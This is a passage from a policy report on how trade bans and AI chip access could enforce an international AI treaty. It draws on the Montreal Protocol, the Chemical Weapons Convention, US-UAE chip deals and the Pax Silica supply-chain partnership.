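Membership grew fastest around the start of the export ban. Of the 55 states that joined in 1992 and 1993, 26 did so between October 1992 and March 1993. Only six of the 55 were new states formed from Yugoslavia, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union, so those breakups explain little of the rise. But members also formally established their fund for developing countries in December 1992, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone how much of the rise was due to the ban and how much to the fund.

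By 1997 only 24 states remained outside the Montreal Protocol. They had about 120 million people in total, and most were newly formed or at war. Membership became universal in 2009, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. The trade rules became relevant again after members agreed in 2016 to limit another group of chemicals, because a state that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-member for the chemicals it covers.

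South Korea is the best evidence that the trade rules influenced a government. Its factories supplied 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected to pay much more for the change than other members would. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and staying outside the treaty put its access to the American and European markets at risk. It joined in February 1992. The OECD bases this account on trade figures and earlier studies, and does not quote Korean officials.

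Most of those electronics contained no CFCs, because manufacturers had used the chemicals only to wash the circuits. The rule that most threatened South Korea was therefore probably the one on products made with CFCs but not containing them, which members abandoned the year after South Korea joined. The threat may have worked because South Korea could not know that members would never carry it out.

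India and China, by contrast, made clear that they would join the ozone treaty only if they received enough financial help. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58 percent between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The OECD thinks this later helped persuade China to bring its final phase-out of CFCs and halons forward from 2010 to 2005.

### How a trade ban can create a tipping point

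*Environment and Statecraft*, a 2003 book by the economist Scott Barrett, explains how a trade ban can make a treaty universal. Each country would normally rather let others pay for protecting the ozone layer. With a ban in place, each new member raises the cost of staying outside. Once enough countries have joined, the rest find it cheaper to join than to stay out, and members rarely have to enforce the ban. Barrett still recommends this approach. In a 2024 article, summarized on Project Syndicate's *Scott Barrett* page, he and his co-authors called for narrow, binding climate agreements modeled on the Montreal Protocol.

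Suppose there are 101 identical countries, and each gains $1 million a year from trade with each of the other 100. Replacing CFCs costs a country $25 million a year. Its own cut is worth only $5 million to it, since the benefit is spread over the whole world, so joining has a net cost of $20 million. Under a trade ban, members also lose their trade with non-members. If n other countries have already joined, the yearly costs in millions of dollars are:

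Cost of joining = 20 + (100 − n)

Cost of staying outside = n

| Other countries that have joined | Cost of joining | Cost of staying outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $120 million | $0 |
| 30 | $90 million | $30 million |
| 60 | $60 million | $60 million |
| 61 | $59 million | $61 million |
| 90 | $30 million | $90 million |

Without the trade ban, joining the treaty always costs a country $20 million more than staying outside, so nobody joins. The ban changes this only once enough countries are members: a country gains by joining if 61 others already have. With fewer than 60 members, those inside would do better to leave, so the ban cannot get the treaty started by itself. If rich countries refunded the $20 million, the tipping point would fall from 60 members to 50.

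The Montreal negotiators also made sure the ban would cover a large market from the start. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it.

The OECD calls this effect of growing membership an "accelerator factor". It says that India and China, which had nearly 40 percent of the world's population, joined because of payments, and that the trade ban then made joining worthwhile for almost every other country.

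### Cheap substitutes and payments to poorer states

Another explanation is that it soon cost very little to join. In the example, if the price of replacing CFCs fell from $25 million to $4 million, a country would gain from joining even without a trade ban.

In 1987 American industries argued that they had no affordable alternatives to CFCs, but DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had already announced that substitutes could be on the market within five years. Electronics manufacturers found that they could clean some circuits with water or redesign their processes to need less cleaning. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year this way. GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* cites several evaluations that found the phase-out faster and cheaper than negotiators had expected.

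Some companies also stood to gain from the treaty. Maxwell (1997) argues that DuPont's pursuit of its economic interests helped shape the rules. Rabe (2026) notes that several large American firms were already patenting the next generation of chemicals and wanted other countries to adopt them quickly.

Poorer states could get help through the Multilateral Fund, which members agreed to create in June 1990. It paid the extra costs of following the treaty, such as converting a refrigerator factory. Members set its budget at $240 million for 1991 to 1993, including $80 million to cover India and China, and added just over $1 billion for the following six years.

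About 25 developing countries, including Brazil, Nigeria, Malaysia and Thailand, had joined the Montreal Protocol by June 1990, before the Fund existed and more than two years before the export ban. They probably joined because the ten-year delay kept the burden of membership low. The OECD credits the Fund with a sharp rise in membership and claims that very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before it, but the joining dates do not support this.

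The Fund mattered more for India and China, which had home markets large enough to support their own CFC industries. It explains South Korea's decision less well, since the country expected high costs and later agreed to a request not to draw on the Fund. Case studies of Thailand, India and South Korea by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggest that trade measures and assistance work best together. The policy analyst Duncan Brack concluded in a 1996 book that the trade rules had significantly helped to attract members.

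### Three schedules of chemicals

Giving up chemical weapons is harder for some governments than giving up CFCs, because they see no good substitute for the weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them. Rautenbach and Kumar describe the trade limits on each schedule in *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Both worked for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty.

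| Schedule | Examples | Rules for trade with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1: weapons and chemicals with few other uses | Sarin, mustard gas | Members may not trade with non-members at all. |
| 2: chemicals with some industrial uses | Thiodiglycol, used in dyeing textiles | Members have had to refuse all trade since 29 April 2000. |
| 3: chemicals that industry uses in large quantities | Phosgene, used in plastics | Members may export if the buyer's government certifies who will use the chemical and for what, and promises not to pass it on. |

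The convention delayed its ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members for three years. Until April 2000, members could still sell them to non-members with a certificate stating how the buyer would use the chemicals. The ban has exceptions for mixtures that contain only a little of a listed chemical and for goods packaged for retail sale.

Rautenbach and Kumar write that the trade limits helped promote universal membership, but do not name a state that joined because of the limits. The pressure on non-members was probably modest, since they could still buy the Schedule 3 chemicals that large industries need most.

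### The states that stayed outside, and how Syria joined

The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members in August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). Israel had signed it in 1993 but never ratified it. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had neither signed nor ratified it.

Israel, Egypt and North Korea have stayed outside the chemical weapons treaty despite more than 25 years of the Schedule 2 trade ban. Dawn's *N Korea, ME states say no to C-arms ban* reported in 2006 that Egypt, Israel, Lebanon and Syria had all blamed conflict in their region for not joining. Rogelio Pfirter, then the OPCW's director, rejected this excuse because many other countries in war zones had joined. North Korea had not answered his requests and was still not answering the OPCW in 2025.

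South Sudan seems to be a different case. One of its officials told an OPCW meeting in 2017 that it had "no reason to sit on the fence" and had nearly finished joining, Arab News reported. It still had not joined eight years later, but it keeps in close contact with the OPCW, so the delay may be due more to a weak government than to any wish to keep weapons.

All four of these states joined the Montreal Protocol and agreed to give up CFCs, but at least three of them have put security ahead of trade in chemicals.

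Syria also joined the Montreal Protocol early, in 1989, but stayed outside the chemical weapons treaty through 13 years of the Schedule 2 ban. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. *Even if Syria Complies on Chemical Arms, Six Others Still at Large* (Global Issues, 2013) described this as a US-Russian proposal to abandon them under the convention. Syria's foreign minister announced on September 10 that the country intended to sign the convention (McBain, *Syria*, 2013), and it became a member in October.

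The threat of force, backed by pressure from Syria's main ally, achieved within weeks what the trade ban had not. But Syria did not keep its promises, and UN and OPCW investigators found that its government used sarin again in 2017. The OPCW was still reporting on the program's destruction in May 2026, in *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

### How chips differ from CFCs and chemical weapons

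Many countries could make CFCs, so a trade ban could hurt non-members only if many countries joined the treaty. *Russia's Non-Compliance Tests the Ozone Regime* (1996) notes that Russia was the main supplier of ozone-depleting chemicals to at least 20 countries. Only a few countries supply advanced chips, so a chip ban could hurt non-members once those countries agreed to it, even if few others had joined.

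This changes Barrett's argument. Countries outside the ozone treaty lost a little more trade in CFCs each time another country joined, whereas countries outside an AI treaty would lose little access to chips until the last important supplier joined, and then suddenly a great deal. A coalition would need to recruit suppliers first, and a single supplier that left could undo the effect.

**Ease of substitution.** Countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators because substitutes were available. Developers have no comparable substitute for accelerators in large training runs, so losing access to chips would hurt more. A government that only wants permitted AI could accept a treaty as easily as most countries accepted the Montreal Protocol, but one that sees forbidden AI as essential to its security might stay out, as North Korea has stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trade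 bans could then do no more than deny it chips.

Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they cannot tell whether a manufacturer used them to wash a circuit board. An AI treaty would have a similar problem with services. Officers can find chips in a shipment, but they cannot tell from a model's answers how much computing its developer used to train it. To keep out services based on forbidden training, members might have to refuse all AI services from a non-member.

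The chemicals themselves were also easy to smuggle. The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tons of illegal trade a year, including new CFCs that traders labeled as recycled. That was about 5 percent of U.S. use in 1986, and each extra ton did only a little more damage. Smuggled chips are more dangerous because a few hundred are enough for a forbidden training run under a ceiling as low as the MIRI draft's.

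Good records can reveal small sales if exporters keep them honestly. According to UNEP, South Korea broke the rules by exporting 37 tons of a controlled chemical in 2008 and 18 tons in 2009 to a state that had not ratified an amendment. Members knew about the sales because South Korea had reported them.

Members of the Montreal Protocol withheld CFCs from non-members while phasing out their own use. They rewarded new members mainly with money, substitute technology and access to markets. An AI treaty would instead reward new members with the restricted good itself, AI chips, which a government could also use to break the treaty.

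Schedule 2 is a closer precedent because it lets members buy chemicals that are useful in both industry and weapons, provided they report the trade and accept inspections. But a dye factory uses up its chemicals, whereas a chip lasts for years and its owner can switch it from permitted to forbidden work at any time. Inspectors would have to keep checking it long after the sale.

Paying governments cash avoids this problem but can create another. Some countries rapidly added capacity to make ozone-depleting chemicals to claim more compensation from the Multilateral Fund. If an AI treaty paid states to surrender their chips, they would have a reason to buy more before joining. Supervised remote access would avoid both problems.

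## The United Arab Emirates: chip access on American conditions

No treaty has yet offered states AI chips in return for obeying limits on AI. The closest case is a series of deals between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a small Gulf state with cheap energy, large investment funds and no advanced chip factories. Its leading AI company is the state-backed G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Starting in 2023, G42 gave up Chinese partners and accepted American rules to get Nvidia's chips. In July 2026 the United States let G42 buy them without a license.

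### G42 gives up its Chinese partners

In October 2023 the United States began to require a license for sales of advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Both countries had close ties to Chinese technology firms, and American officials worried that the chips would end up in China, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations. Some large Gulf projects stopped or fell behind. Chinese companies then offered Gulf governments AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

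G42 chose to work with the United States over China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it would phase out Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 he said it had also sold its investments in China. The public evidence for both steps comes mainly from the company itself, and some American officials remained doubtful. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that the State Department hinted at continuing concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei.

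Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between the companies. They wrote it in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Microsoft says the agreement is binding and holds both companies to American standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on who their customers are.

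ECFR describes the 2023 rule as effectively barring Nvidia's best chips from the Gulf, but Microsoft got licenses and, under the Biden administration, brought in chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed at 16-bit precision, so the chips were equivalent to roughly 6,800 H100s. Connected in one cluster, they could have reached 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, in less than five days. The UAE therefore had enough computing power for a run the treaty would forbid before any of the larger deals began.

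### The five-gigawatt campus

Donald Trump and the UAE's president announced a data center campus during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. It would cover ten square miles and use five gigawatts of power, enough for about 3.5 million H100s. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate the data centers.

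The UAE also promised to pay for data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report published by KSL, quotes the White House on both promises. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) also announces more than $200 billion in commercial deals, on top of an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

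The Commerce Department did not give a number of chips in its announcement. Reuters' sources gave a figure of 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and much of the rest to American companies in the UAE, according to PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports*, which relied on Bloomberg's reporting.

The campus's first large project is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to an official Emirati statement on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start working in 2026.

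### Chips licensed and chips delivered

Approvals came slowly, and the first licenses after the May agreement included none for G42. In November 2025, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi company. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, half the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42 would need many more to carry out its plans.

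Deliveries were slower still. In May 2026, the Emirati ambassador announced that a first batch of chips had arrived and that more would follow within months (Ata, *Al Otaiba*). Just Security found no published number for this batch and reported that G42 had received nothing else before the rules changed in July.

| Approval or plan | Buyer | Quantity | Known deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses under Biden | Microsoft | Equal to 21,500 A100s (about 6,800 H100s) | All of them |
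| Reported plan, May 2025 | All buyers in the UAE | 500,000 chips a year | None under the plan itself, since buyers still needed licenses |
| Licenses, September 2025 | Microsoft | Equal to 60,400 A100s (about 19,000 H100s) | Microsoft announced permission to ship, without a delivery figure |
| License, November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s (about 80,000 H100s) | A first batch of unknown size by May 2026 |
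| License-free access, July 2026 | The government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies | No limit | Stargate UAE was not yet running in November 2026 |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* page, updated on November 18, listed the site's current computing capacity as zero. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 200 megawatts in December 2026, with computing power equivalent to about 253,000 H100s, and one gigawatt in January 2028, equivalent to about two million. The gigawatt cluster could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a day and a half. But Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site dates from November 2025, before the war with Iran, so the December 2026 date may be optimistic.

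### How the conditions work

Chip ownership varies by site. Microsoft runs its own data centers in the UAE. At Stargate UAE, Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. An operator controls how a chip is used day to day, but the owner can sell or move it, so an arrangement like Stargate's depends on the American operator staying in charge of a building and machines it doesn't own.

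Under the May 2025 agreement, only the largest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers may use the campus's computing directly. They have to check who their customers are. Without these checks, Chinese developers could rent the chips.

Inspection is the least public of the American conditions. The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised to monitor compliance, but did not explain what the companies had to do. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish the requirements. G42 (2025) said its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips under guidelines from the department. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the American official Jacob Helberg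 has described a voluntary G42 system that tracks how its clusters are used and verifies the users.

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that smuggling would be easy to detect. He said the newest server racks are about 2.4 meters tall and weigh 1,600 kilograms, so an inspector could visit a data center and "count the racks" (The National, 2025). Counting racks would work well against theft, but inspectors would need the operator's records to learn who was renting the chips or what they were training.

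The requirements have not been published, so nobody outside the two governments and the companies can tell which violation would make the United States stop approving chip exports to G42. The obvious penalty is to stop further shipments, but neither the May 2025 announcement nor the July 2026 rule provides for taking back chips that have already arrived.

None of the published conditions limits the size of a training run. They are meant to keep American chips away from China, and a company could meet all of them while training far above any ceiling in the draft treaties. A treaty coalition could reuse the checks on customers and the American operators, but it would also need access to the training itself.

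### License-free access from July 2026

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE from a group of countries that the United States restricts over missile technology to a group of close American allies. Its place in the first group had made the UAE subject to the 2023 chip rule. Just Security describes the change as giving the Emirati government and G42 near-unfettered access.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows chips to go without a license only to Emirati government agencies, G42, Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. All other buyers in the UAE still need a license, as does anyone transferring chips to them within the country. Companies not on the list can apply to join it.

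The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless the department gives notice otherwise. By then they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again to keep their status. Just Security reports an Emirati promise that American investors would own most of G42. American ownership would give American authorities more power over the company than a promise about its conduct, although its chips and many of its staff would still be in the UAE.

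Dropping the licenses also removed conditions attached to them, including, as Just Security points out, limits on remote use by Chinese companies. The department's November 2026 restrictions on China partly closed this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that they require licenses for chips used in data centers that supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The July approvals did not exempt anyone from controls based on how a buyer uses the chips, so the new requirement probably covers G42 too.

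### How much the chips explain

The strongest evidence that chips changed Emirati conduct comes from the months after October 2023, when G42 gave up Chinese equipment and investments and accepted American standards, even though it had Chinese offers with few conditions. G42 must have valued American chips highly to do this, and the timing is also consistent with chips being the reason.

But the United States had other kinds of influence over the UAE. It has long been the country's main military partner and named it a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. An Emirati government worried about Iran would have had good reason to satisfy Washington even if Nvidia's chips had been no better than Huawei's. In January 2026, the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries in the AI supply chain. It did not break with China, and Just Security saw no visible concessions on the UAE's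 relations with China or Russia in return for the July rule.

The UAE also had capital and energy that American companies wanted, and Nvidia wanted customers there. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes capital and energy as key inputs for data centers. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi while funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

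American officials used some of their leverage to secure investment. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 exports only after pressing the UAE to carry out its investment pledges. Supplier governments in a coalition enforcing a treaty would also be tempted to ask chip buyers for investment in factories at home instead of stricter AI rules, because voters notice factories sooner.

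The official reasons for the July 2026 rule included the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war on Iran, its trade controls, and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States, a figure that probably includes pledges. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance to American strategy toward Iran.

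Private interests may have played a part. Just Security notes that the Emirati national security adviser bought a $500 million stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, used that company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the July rule promised MGX favorable treatment of its license applications and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify. The timing does not prove that these deals influenced the rule, but other governments may suspect that they did, and would then see less reason to earn chips through good conduct.

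Access to American chips therefore explains G42's choices in 2023 and 2024 fairly well, but it explains much less of Emirati foreign policy. The better terms of 2026 seem to have resulted more from war and investment than from anything the UAE did about AI.

### Whether delivered chips shift the leverage

Some critics think large deliveries shift leverage to the buyer. Once the UAE has the chips, an American threat to withhold them loses much of its force, and the UAE can threaten to move closer to China. Just Security argues that the July rule gave up control over computing, perhaps one of America's most valuable assets in the coming years, for little in return. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, an analysis from Georgetown's CSET, warned that without sustained American leverage the Gulf partnerships could become American "in name only".

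Supporters can point out that American companies would run the campus's data centers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stressed this when the campus was announced and said that security guarantees would prevent chips from being diverted. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputed criticism of the July rule and said it would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The UAE would also have to keep buying chips, because old ones wear out and newer ones soon outperform them.

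Without new chip orders, the UAE's share of the world's computing capacity would shrink quickly, which would ruin its plan to become a global AI hub. Its plans also rely heavily on Nvidia. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes the Gulf's AI projects as a huge bet on the company. But dependence on new chips would not stop someone from using chips already in the country for one forbidden training run.

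American operators would make such a run harder. If the UAE expelled them, its own engineers would have to take over, and Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the country's AI talent studied in the UAE. Foreign staff could leave quickly in a crisis. But G42 says it already operates three of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, so it could probably keep at least part of a large cluster working. American operators also stand to lose money from a cut-off, so Microsoft and OpenAI would have a strong reason to lobby against one.

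The events of 2026 don't fit the critics' argument exactly. The United States loosened its conditions when G42 had received only a first batch of chips and Stargate UAE was not running. By then the UAE had gained a stronger position through its money and its help in the war. Whether a large stock of chips would strengthen that position further is untested.

The war weakened the UAE in other ways. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain early in the conflict, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in August. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. According to an analysis in Just Security, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States if the war added six months to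 construction, 10 percent to building costs other than computers, and a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the investment.

Nvidia said in October that its plans for the Middle East had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). But six people familiar with the Emirati government's plans told Reuters that it was rethinking where and how to build AI data centers (The Straits Times, 2026, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The government now plans a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one campus, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

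Dispersed sites make sense for a country under missile attack, but they would make a treaty harder to enforce. American inspectors would have more buildings to visit and records from more operators to compare. If the UAE later broke an agreement, other governments would also find it harder to destroy the chips by force, the last resort in the MIRI draft.

G42's approval expires in April 2027, which will test how much control the United States has kept. If G42 is still Emirati and the Commerce Department renews its access, other buyers will learn that they can ignore such deadlines. If the department refuses, G42 will keep the chips it has already received, and the eight American companies can keep importing chips into the UAE because their approvals have no expiry date.

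## Pax Silica: a supply-chain club that states choose to join

The UAE is one of 27 members of Pax Silica, a partnership that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and data centers that AI needs. Its members, all of which chose to join, include four of the five countries that control the supply of AI chips. A treaty coalition might therefore try to build on it, although the members have promised each other very little and the United States has not made chip sales depend on membership.

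### How the club grew from 7 members to 27

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads the initiative. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the UAE and Australia joined the United States at the first summit in Washington on December 12, 2025. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD attended as guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. Seven countries, including Singapore, signed the declaration that day, as Azernews' *U.S., S. Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration* (2025) reported, while the Netherlands and the UAE waited.

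| Period | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel, Australia | 7 |
| January to May 2026 | Qatar, UAE, India, Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | 14 |
| June 2026 | European Union, Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay | 26 |
| July 2026 | Italy | 27 |

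The table counts the Netherlands from June, when it announced its participation, although it had been a "non-signing partner" since December.

Taiwan, the home of TSMC, has still not joined. It attended the second summit in June 2026 as a non-signatory, and the State Department praised its manufacturing as a key part of the AI revolution (TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026)). Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America lists the absence of Canada and Mexico among criticisms of the club (Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*).

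Members don't have to choose between Washington and Beijing. Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China founded.

### What signatories promise

The Pax Silica declaration is about a page long. Signatories say they will cooperate on investment screening, build trusted data centers and networks, and protect sensitive technologies. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. Nearly every promise is worded with a verb such as "intend", "seek" or "encourage". The declaration sets no chip quantities or deadlines, does not define a trusted partner, and includes no inspections or penalties.

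The declaration's wording has also softened. The table compares the December 2025 text, which NE Global printed in full, with the *Pax Silica Declaration* that the Lithuanian government posted on its website in September 2026.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies to reduce | "Coercive" ones | "Excessive" ones |
| Protecting technology | "Coordinating the enforcement" of members' policies against "countries or entities of concern" | "Cooperation on the enforcement" of members' policies, with no such countries mentioned |
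| Networks and data centers | "Only trusted" ones, free from control by countries of concern | "Trusted" ones |
| President Trump | A paragraph on his call for new economic alliances | No mention |

Neither version names China, but the first was much more clearly about it. Without the word "only", a government that still uses some Chinese equipment can sign more comfortably. The State Department was using some of the softer phrases by the summer of 2026, when most of the European and Latin American members joined. The changes probably made joining easier for them.

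In both versions, members talk about enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own export rules. A treaty coalition would need its suppliers to apply the same rule to the same buyers, because one willing seller is enough to supply a haven.

### The June 2026 summit and Pax Pass

At the second summit, on June 25 and 26, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI. They promised regulation that favors innovation, joint research on energy and minerals, and wider access to computing, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Bahrain signed it without belonging to Pax Silica. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a pledge to put growth ahead of strict regulation.

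Helberg said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*). Members of an AI treaty would have to promise nearly the opposite, so Pax Silica's political direction is a bigger obstacle to reusing it for a treaty than its loose wording is.

Helberg also announced Pax Pass, a system to speed AI goods through customs while checking where they came from. Panama will try it first. The plans are in a funding notice, the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026):

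1. Software combines a shipment's security filings, cargo manifests and, if the shipper provides them, invoices. It then looks for anomalies.
2. X-ray images and photographs help to show whether the goods match their description and quantity.
3. Shippers that pass can enter a registry of trusted companies, and customs officers in participating countries send their cargo through a "Fast Lane".
4. A cryptographically signed log records who has handled the goods, from the freight facility to the destination port.

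The log resembles the record of custody in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Bean thinks this kind of tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. It would help most with chips that disappear in transit. A buyer who wants to resell chips secretly can wait until they arrive at the declared port, and a smuggler can use ordinary customs instead of the Fast Lane. The department mentions verifying "end-use deployment", but its description of the log covers nothing after the chips reach the port.

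In February 2026, the Emirati company G42 proposed a system that would continuously verify the location, control and authorized use of American chips in its data centers, Middle East AI News reported. G42 suggested that other Pax Silica members copy the system, but states do not have to adopt it to join the club or stay in it.

The State Department planned to spend up to $50 million on Pax Pass over about two years. Malay Mail (2026) reported in August that the department was still seeking to work with Congress to commit the money. In March, the department launched a larger Pax Silica Fund, which is supposed to put $250 million into mines, factories and infrastructure and attract private investors. Both still faced questions about financing and monitoring in December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026).

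Outsiders may also benefit from these projects. The department's priority countries for Pax Pass include Indonesia, Taiwan, Turkey and Vietnam, none of which has signed the declaration.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Combs (2026) describes it in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* as an effort to combat the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories agreed on a definition of sensitive technology that includes software, components and production knowledge whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks.

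They also planned five working groups, which Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) lists by subject:

- policies to encourage innovation
- use of AI in strategic industries
- security of production chains
- secure hubs for investment and supply
- resilience of technological infrastructure

The group on production chains seems the most likely place to discuss chip diversion. But the declaration creates no trade bans, tariffs or treaty obligations, and each government will decide later what to do. The US Commerce Department tightened its controls on China the next day under American law, without needing the other nine governments to agree.

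The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE, which were also the first ten countries to sign the original declaration. None of the later members took part, and neither did the Netherlands, whose lithography machines are one of the most important chokepoints. Perhaps the United States invited only the early members. If it invited everyone, fewer than half signed even a non-binding text about protecting technology.

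### Whether members get more chips

The United States doesn't base its chip rules on membership in Pax Silica. The State Department runs the club, but the Commerce Department decides which countries and buyers need a license. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* points out that, in the week of the first summit, the United States said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Singapore helped found the club but later faced a new American license requirement.

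| Country | Position in Pax Silica | Treatment under American chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Member since January 2026 | Approved buyers have not needed a license since July 2026 |
| Singapore | Founding member | A new license requirement after it joined |
| Qatar and Kazakhstan | Members since January and June 2026 | License required under the October 2023 rule |
| Canada, France and Taiwan | Have not signed | No license required under the October 2023 rule |
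| Saudi Arabia | Outside | License required, but its company Humain got approval for as many chips as G42 in November 2025 |
| China | Outside | Permission for H200 sales in December 2025, and tighter controls in November 2026 |

The UAE is the only country in the table whose treatment clearly improved after it joined. Membership probably contributed less to the improvement than Emirati investment and help in the war with Iran.

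Membership did not guarantee access to AI models either. The National reported that in June, the month of the second summit, the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. This included citizens of member countries, although members had named frontier models as an area for partnership. A State Department representative replied that American dominance in technology is compatible with protecting critical technologies.

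A member can take part in the club's discussions, compete for projects and perhaps use the Fast Lane. Bean, writing after the June summit, found few tangible results. He describes the club as a hub with spokes, in which countries sign a common declaration but the United States makes separate deals with each of them. A government that wants chips still has to negotiate with Washington on its own.

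### Shared security or dependence on the United States

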